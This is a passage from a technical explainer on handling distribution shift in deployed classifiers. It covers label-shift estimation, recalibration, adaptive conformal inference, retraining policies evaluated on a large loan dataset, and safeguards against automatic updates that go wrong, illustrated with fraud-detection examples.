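Suppose 1,100 of today's 10,000 cases trigger alerts, a share of 0.11. Solving for π′ gives (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08. The base rate has risen from 2% to 8%, so the threshold on the old score should fall from 0.10 to about 0.025.

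With more than two classes, the same reasoning needs a table of how the model's answers matched the outcomes before the shift. For two classes, as shares of all cases, the table is:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| No alert | 0.004 | 0.931 |

Let w1 be the factor by which events have become more common and w0 the factor for other cases. The new shares of alerts and non-alerts then give two equations:

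0.016 × w1 + 0.049 × w0 = 0.11

0.004 × w1 + 0.931 × w0 = 0.89

The solution is w1 = 4 and w0 = 0.94. Multiplying the old base rate of 2% by w1 again gives a new base rate of 8%. Lipton and colleagues use these factors to weight the old training cases and refit the classifier, but an operator could also use the new base rate to move the threshold.

This estimate doesn't require calibrated scores, but the model must raise alerts more often for events than for other cases. If it raised alerts on 5% of both groups, the share of alerts would be 5% whatever the base rate. Errors also grow when the model separates the groups poorly, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two alert rates. Here that difference is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and chance variation in the daily share of alerts gives the estimate of 8% a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the sensitivity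 were only 10%, the difference would be 0.05, and the same variation would have 15 times the effect on the estimate.

The old table can be wrong too. If the true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 6.8% instead of 8%. At a low base rate, an error of this size can make the estimate negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which avoids an impossible result but doesn't correct the estimate.

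They tested the method on small-image datasets with label shift they had created themselves, so the assumption held by design. They also warn that a correction may make the classifier worse if the base rate hasn't changed, and suggest correcting only after a test indicates a shift. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published an earlier version of the basic estimator in 1966.

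### Repeating the estimate as cases arrive

Lipton and colleagues leave a version for continuous streams to future work, but they describe the trade-off it faces. A long window of recent cases reduces chance error but includes older data. Suppose the base rate is near 8% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a day:

| Window | Typical chance error | Lag behind today's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.42 points | None |
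| 4 days | 0.21 points | 0.15 points |
| 30 days | 0.08 points | 1.45 points |

Four days would be a good choice here, but the best window depends on how fast the base rate is changing, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

Another option is to move the estimate part of the way towards each day's value. If it moves a tenth of the way each day and the base rate jumps from 2% to 8%, the estimate will be about 5.1% after a week. A larger fraction catches up sooner but also follows more of the daily noise.

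### When label shift is the wrong assumption

If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the estimate can move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose fraud stays at 2%, but honest customers start shopping in ways that used to be typical of thieves. The same inputs now carry a lower risk, which is concept drift. Specificity falls from 95% to 90%, and the system raises 160 correct alerts and 980 false ones.

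The method uses only the total number of alerts, 1,140. It estimates a base rate of 8.5%, assuming specificity is still 95%, and lowers the threshold to 0.024. False alerts have already doubled, and the lower threshold adds more. If the odds of fraud have in fact halved at every score near the threshold, the right threshold is about 0.18.

A rise in fraud can also go unnoticed. Suppose fraudsters learn to avoid detection, so sensitivity falls to 40% while the base rate doubles to 4%. The system then raises 160 correct alerts and 480 false ones, 640 in total. The estimated base rate is 1.9%, so the operator would raise the threshold slightly even though fraud has doubled.

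Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. If the label-shift assumption holds, the old cases, weighted by the estimated factors, should have roughly the same mix of inputs as the new cases. A clear mismatch is a reason not to apply the correction, but a match doesn't prove that the assumption is right. When the fraudsters in an earlier example switched from high-scoring to low-scoring payments, the inputs and the number of alerts stayed the same. The method would have estimated an unchanged base rate of 2% and passed the check, while the daily cost rose from 850 to 1,600.

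### Recalibration with recent outcomes

An operator who has recent labels can correct the scores without assuming label shift. The simplest recalibration adds one constant to the log-odds of every score, which corrects scores that are all too high or too low. Platt scaling also multiplies the log-odds by a second constant, so it can correct scores that are too spread out.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a staircase that can have any shape as long as it never goes down. Suppose 1,000 recent cases at each of four scores had these outcomes:

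| Old score | Observed share of events | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 6% | 0.055 |
| 0.15 | 5% | 0.055 |
| 0.20 | 12% | 0.120 |

The observed share is lower in the group with an old score of 0.15 than in the group with 0.10, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their average share. At a threshold of 0.10, only cases with an old score of 0.20 still trigger alerts.

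More flexible recalibration methods need more labelled cases. If the true risk in a group is 10%, the observed rate typically varies by about 1 percentage point with 1,000 cases and by 3 points with 100. An operator who recalibrates small groups every month may therefore switch a group's alerts on and off by chance. Adding a single constant to every score gives more stable results because the constant is estimated from all the cases, but it doesn't correct errors that differ from one score to another.

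### Adaptive conformal inference

Some methods adjust after every outcome instead of waiting for a batch. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a set of plausible answers. If a hospital's model forecasts 200 emergency patients for tomorrow, and 90% of its past forecasts were off by no more than 15, the prediction set is 185 to 215. About 90% of such sets will contain the true number if new days resemble the old ones, but the share may be much lower if conditions change.

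Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the share near its target by changing how wide the sets are. In general, a conformity score S(x, y) measures how badly an answer y fits the model's prediction for x. In the hospital example, it is the distance between y and the forecast. The prediction set at step t contains every answer whose conformity score is no higher than a limit, and a share 1 − α_t of past conformity scores lie at or below that limit. After each outcome, the method updates α_t:

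α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. Suppose α and α_t are both 0.10 and γ is 0.01. After an error, the new value of α_t is 0.10 + 0.01 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.091. The next set uses a limit that covers 90.9% of past conformity scores instead of 90%, so it is usually a little wider. After a correct set, the new value is 0.101 and the next set is slightly narrower. One error lowers α_t as much as nine correct sets raise it, so α_t stays level only if one set in ten is wrong.

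The same update can control which decisions a bank automates. Let the conformity score of an answer be 1 minus the probability the model gives it. If the limit is 0.80, the set for a payment with a fraud score between 0.20 and 0.80 contains both "fraud" and "legitimate". The bank can refer these payments to staff and decide the others automatically. If errors push the limit up to 0.90, both thresholds move, and staff receive all payments with scores between 0.10 and 0.90.

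Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T × γ).

With α_1 = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.91 / (0.01 × T), or 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000. For a target of 10%, the error rate must therefore lie between 0.9% and 19.1% after 1,000 steps, and between about 9.1% and 10.9% after 10,000.

The proof holds however the data change. If α_t falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't be wrong and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must be wrong and α_t falls. This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Each error lowers α_t by 0.009 and each correct set raises it by 0.001, so it can stay in this range only if close to 10% of the sets are wrong.

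The researchers applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a step size of 0.005, and report that it performed well on all of them. For four stocks where a fixed α clearly failed, they plotted the share of correct sets over moving periods of 500 trading days. The fixed version failed to cover the mortgage company Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's share of correct sets stayed close enough to 90% for chance alone to explain the difference.

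### What the average leaves open

The average error over all cases is a poor measure of the error in a small group. In the running example, a system that never raised an alert would easily meet a 10% error target while missing all 200 frauds a day. A bank could run a separate update for fraud cases, but it would need to find out about the frauds it missed.

The average can also hide bad periods. Starting from α_t = 0.10 with a step size of 0.01, the method can be wrong 12 times in a row before the set includes everything. A long run of correct sets allows even more consecutive errors. If 400 correct sets in a row have raised α_t to 0.50, the method can then be wrong 56 times in a row. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream as weaker than the usual coverage guarantee. Later methods change the step size over time or combine several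 versions of the update, which can help the sets adapt sooner.

Late outcomes weaken the guarantee too. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses forecasts whose outcomes arrive τ steps later. With a delay of five steps, the outcome of step 1 sets the level for step 6, step 2 for step 7, and so on. The method therefore behaves like five separate copies, each with a fifth of the data. If all the copies start at the same value, the bound becomes τ times as large. A delay of ten steps raises the bound after 10,000 steps from 0.0091 to 0.091.

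How much a delay matters depends on how long old errors remain informative. If successive forecast errors have a correlation of 0.95, errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.60, but if the initial correlation is 0.60, it falls to about 0.006 over the same interval. El Halabi and Brandt therefore compare the delay with the time the correlation takes to fade. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when the errors were correlated, but less well when the amount of variation changed or the process switched between states.

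Other papers relax different assumptions about outcome labels. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows outcomes to arrive up to D rounds late, which multiplies some constants in its bounds by D. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers systems that receive an outcome only when they request it, and handles delays by running several copies of its algorithm in turn. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers operators who can track only some unfinished cases and must choose which.

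Some label delays also depend on the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a guarantee for late labels, but only if the delay is independent of the outcome. The lender in an earlier example doesn't meet this condition, because it may learn of a default after 20 days but can't count a loan as good until day 90.

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, rules out one kind of bad period by requiring that the number of errors never exceed a fixed share of the cases so far. For instance, an inspector might have the resources to correct one missed fault for every ten parts and be unable to use resources meant for later parts. With a 10% limit, the first nine sets must include every possible answer, because a single error in fewer than ten cases would exceed the limit.

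Liu proves that such a limit makes the sets larger overall, even if the operator knows the distribution perfectly and it never changes. If the operator wants to keep the expected total extra set size low at every point up to round T, that total grows in proportion to the cube root of T. It is about ten times as large after a million rounds as after a thousand, so the average extra size per round becomes small. The analysis requires each outcome to be known before the next prediction. The limit also applies only to the total number of errors since the start, so it still allows a cluster of errors after a good period and doesn't protect subgroups.

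### An experiment with 1.35 million loans

Conformal methods change the prediction sets but leave the underlying model as it is. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for recalibrating and retraining the model itself. They used 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, of which about 20% ended in default. A gradient-boosting model predicted default from ten inputs, such as income and credit score. After training on loans from before 2010, the researchers tested five policies on the nine years from 2010 to 2018:

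1. **Static.** Never change the model.
2. **Yearly recalibration.** Apply isotonic regression to the previous year's outcomes.
3. **Yearly retraining.** Refit the model on the previous three years.
4. **Triggered updates.** Recalibrate or retrain only when the data and the model's performance meet set conditions.
5. **A sweep of triggers.** Try many limits for the triggered policy and compare the results.

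The trigger uses a drift score, which averages the change in the numerical inputs and the change in the categorical ones. It works as follows:

| Drift score | Model's performance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | Calibration acceptable | None |
| Moderate | Calibration poor | Recalibrate |
| High | Calibration and AUC acceptable | Retrain |
| High | Calibration or AUC poor | Retrain and recalibrate |

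The researchers assign a cost of 1 unit to recalibrating, 5 to retraining and 6 to doing both. They judge each policy by its cost and its volatility, which is the average absolute yearly change in AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in calibration error. The sweep tried 69 pairs of drift limits, which produced 23 distinct results. The table shows the lowest-cost policy among those reported from the sweep. The triggered policy is the one from the same sweep with the lowest volatility among those with a cost of at most 15.

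| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |
| Cheapest policy in the sweep | 0.641 | 0.026 | 0.0349 | 11 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made it more variable, which the researchers attribute to fitting a flexible curve to one year's outcomes at a time. Yearly retraining ranked borrowers best. The triggered policy had the lowest volatility and cost 73% less than yearly retraining.

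### How much the 73% is worth

The saving depends on assumed costs. At the study's prices, the triggered policy's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7, but its reported cost is 12. The reported cost of the cheapest policy in the sweep is also 5 more than the total for its listed actions, so the extra 5 may be the initial training. However, the static policy's reported cost is 0, even though it also had an initial training.

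The saving depends less on the price ratio than one might expect. Even if retraining cost only twice as much as recalibration, the triggered policy would cost 6 units and yearly retraining 18, a saving of 67%, assuming the 12 units include the initial training. A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out the cost of bad loans. Out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower, the triggered policy ranks about two fewer correctly than yearly retraining does. If one unit is $10,000, the triggered policy saves $330,000 in maintenance over nine years, but 100 extra defaults at $5,000 each would cost $500,000.

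Low volatility is also a doubtful goal by itself, because a model that was equally bad every year would have zero volatility and so score better than one that improved. The triggered policy made one more recalibration than the cheapest policy in the sweep, which lowered volatility by 18% but raised the average calibration error from 0.026 to 0.032. A lender with a fixed threshold would probably prefer the cheapest policy's more accurate probabilities. Yearly retraining did slightly better than the triggered policy on a measure that counts only harmful changes.

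The researchers also chose the policy with hindsight. They took the candidate drift limits from the drift they observed between 2010 and 2018, and the performance limits from the static model's results in the same years. They then selected the final policy by its volatility in those years. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the limits came from data before 2010, which contradicts this description, and they report slightly different drift limits in different places. A fair test would choose the limits using early years and evaluate them on later ones.

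With only nine yearly results, the difference in volatility between the triggered policy and yearly retraining is too small to establish which is steadier. The 95% interval is 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The static policy's measured volatility is below its own interval, probably because the method draws years at random, which disrupts the order that volatility depends on. The researchers call these intervals exploratory.

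The policy needs outcomes as well as inputs. The study assumes that all of a year's defaults are known by the end of that year, but Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that lenders learn of many defaults later. Even with complete outcomes, the trigger does nothing while the drift score is low. If borrowers with the same inputs became much riskier, the AUC and calibration could get much worse without triggering a response.

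### Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of retraining

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, an algorithm that decides when to retrain by comparing the "staleness cost" of the current model's errors with the cost of retraining. Both are measured in the same units, so an operator might decide, for example, that five seconds of computing are worth 150 wrong answers. CARA gives more weight to the model's recent errors on cases that resemble current requests. In the paper's example, a company predicts house prices for customers who mostly ask about mansions, so retraining will hardly help them if only the prices of studio flats change.

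One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a limit, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at regular intervals. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis choose the limits and the interval using earlier data and test them on later batches, so they don't rely on hindsight as the loan study did. They report better accuracy than standard drift detectors, with fewer retrainings.

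Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes almost stable data and a task whose difficulty does not change. Their method forecasts how the current model and possible future models will perform, and uses the uncertainty of these forecasts in deciding whether to retrain. They report that it did better than existing methods on seven datasets, two of them synthetic. They also found that retraining after every drift alarm works well when retraining is cheap, but leads to far too much retraining when it is expensive.

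They derive a simple upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let ρ be the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every decision in one period wrong. Let L be the most that the error rate can differ between models trained on consecutive periods when both face the same data. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

T − √(ρ / L).

Suppose retraining costs $50,000, the system makes 10,000 decisions per period, and each error costs $10. Then ρ is 0.5. If L is 0.005, √(ρ/L) is 10, so retraining can't pay for itself within ten periods. Over 12 periods, the company should retrain at most twice. L is hard to know in advance, and a sudden change in fraud could make it much larger than an estimate based on past data.

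### How automatic updates go wrong

Automatic updating can shorten the delay between detecting a problem and changing the decisions, but it can also act on a false signal, such as chance variation, before anyone notices. For example, if an operator labels 500 random cases each week to estimate a true base rate of 2%, the sample will usually contain between 4 and 16 events, which gives an estimate between 0.8% and 3.2%. The odds correction would then move the threshold anywhere between 0.22 and 0.06, although the base rate had not changed.

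Delays can make an update oscillate. Suppose the scores are 4 percentage points too low, and each month the operator adds the whole error found in the previous month's outcomes to the scores. The table shows how far the scores are below the true risk. Negative numbers mean the scores are too high.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
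| A quarter of the correction | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The full correction never settles, because the operator keeps correcting errors that an earlier correction has already removed. Correcting a quarter of the error is slower but doesn't overshoot. The operator could also record which version of the scores produced each outcome and apply the correction to that version, as the delayed conformal update does.

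A system's own decisions can bias its updates. Suppose a bank counts only the frauds its alerts uncover. It finds 160 of 200 frauds, concludes that the base rate is 1.6% and raises its threshold to 0.12. If the system then catches only 152 frauds, the apparent base rate falls to 1.52% and the threshold rises to 0.13. The threshold may eventually stop rising, but it will be too high, and the falling number of recorded frauds will seem to justify it.

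Criminals can exploit the same mechanism. In the running example, a gang could make 2,000 small, harmless payments a day that never trigger alerts. The system would still raise 650 alerts, but on 12,000 payments. Black-box shift estimation would put the base rate at about 0.6% and raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.29. With 5,000 such payments, the estimate would be negative, and software that replaced it with zero would stop raising alerts.

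Test-time adaptation carries a risk of a different kind. It adjusts a model to new cases as they arrive, without labels, and one common approach is to make the model's answers more confident. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a score s is

−s × ln(s) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − s).

The uncertainty is 0.33 for a score of 0.10, 0.20 for a score of 0.05 and 0.06 for a score of 0.01. Most payments in the running example are legitimate and have low scores, so the easiest way to reduce the average uncertainty is to lower every score. If nothing else limits the adaptation, the scores approach zero and the alerts stop, while the model would seem to be improving if judged by its confidence. Researchers call this outcome collapse.

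### Safeguards

Capping the size of each step reduces the effect of many of these errors. An operator might allow the odds at the threshold to change by at most 25% a week, and require a person's approval for any threshold outside the range from 0.05 to 0.20. The gang's harmless payments could then do only limited damage before someone looked into the change. The cap also slows necessary corrections. If the base rate really rose to 8%, reaching the right threshold of 0.025 would take six weeks, and the part of the change below 0.05 would need approval. The same trade-off applies to conformal updates. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, two errors in a row would move α_t from 0.10 to −0.08, and the next set would include every possible answer.

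Before an update takes effect, the operator can compare the old and new rules on a holdout sample of recent labelled cases. The sample should include cases without alerts. It should also come from a source that the operator has checked separately, because a model that has learned from scrambled laboratory results will pass a test on equally scrambled results. The sample also needs enough events. A random 1,000 payments would include only about 20 frauds, so a difference of one or two missed frauds would mean little. If the operator tries many versions and keeps the best, it needs a second, untouched sample to test that version, which may have scored best by chance.

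A shadow run can test a single new version or the whole updating procedure. To test the procedure, the operator can record the changes it would make over several months without applying them, then repeat the run on copies of the data with deliberate faults, such as late outcomes, an empty field or a flood of harmless payments. The second run shows how far each fault can move the threshold before a safeguard stops it. In their review of digital twins, Chen and colleagues similarly pair continual validation with continual adaptation.

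The fallback needs testing too, because an earlier version may be out of date. Referring cases to people can also cost more than it saves. If the alert system fails and staff check 650 of the day's 10,000 payments at random, they will find about 13 of the 200 frauds. The 637 checks on legitimate payments and the 187 missed frauds will cost 637 + 187 × 9 = 2,320 in total, compared with 1,800 for checking nothing.

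A simple rule for choosing which payments to check could do better. If overseas payments carry an 11% risk, as in an earlier example, checking 650 of them would find about 71 or 72 frauds and bring the daily cost to about 1,735, only slightly less than the cost of checking nothing. If the overseas risk fell below 10%, this rule would cost more than it saved.
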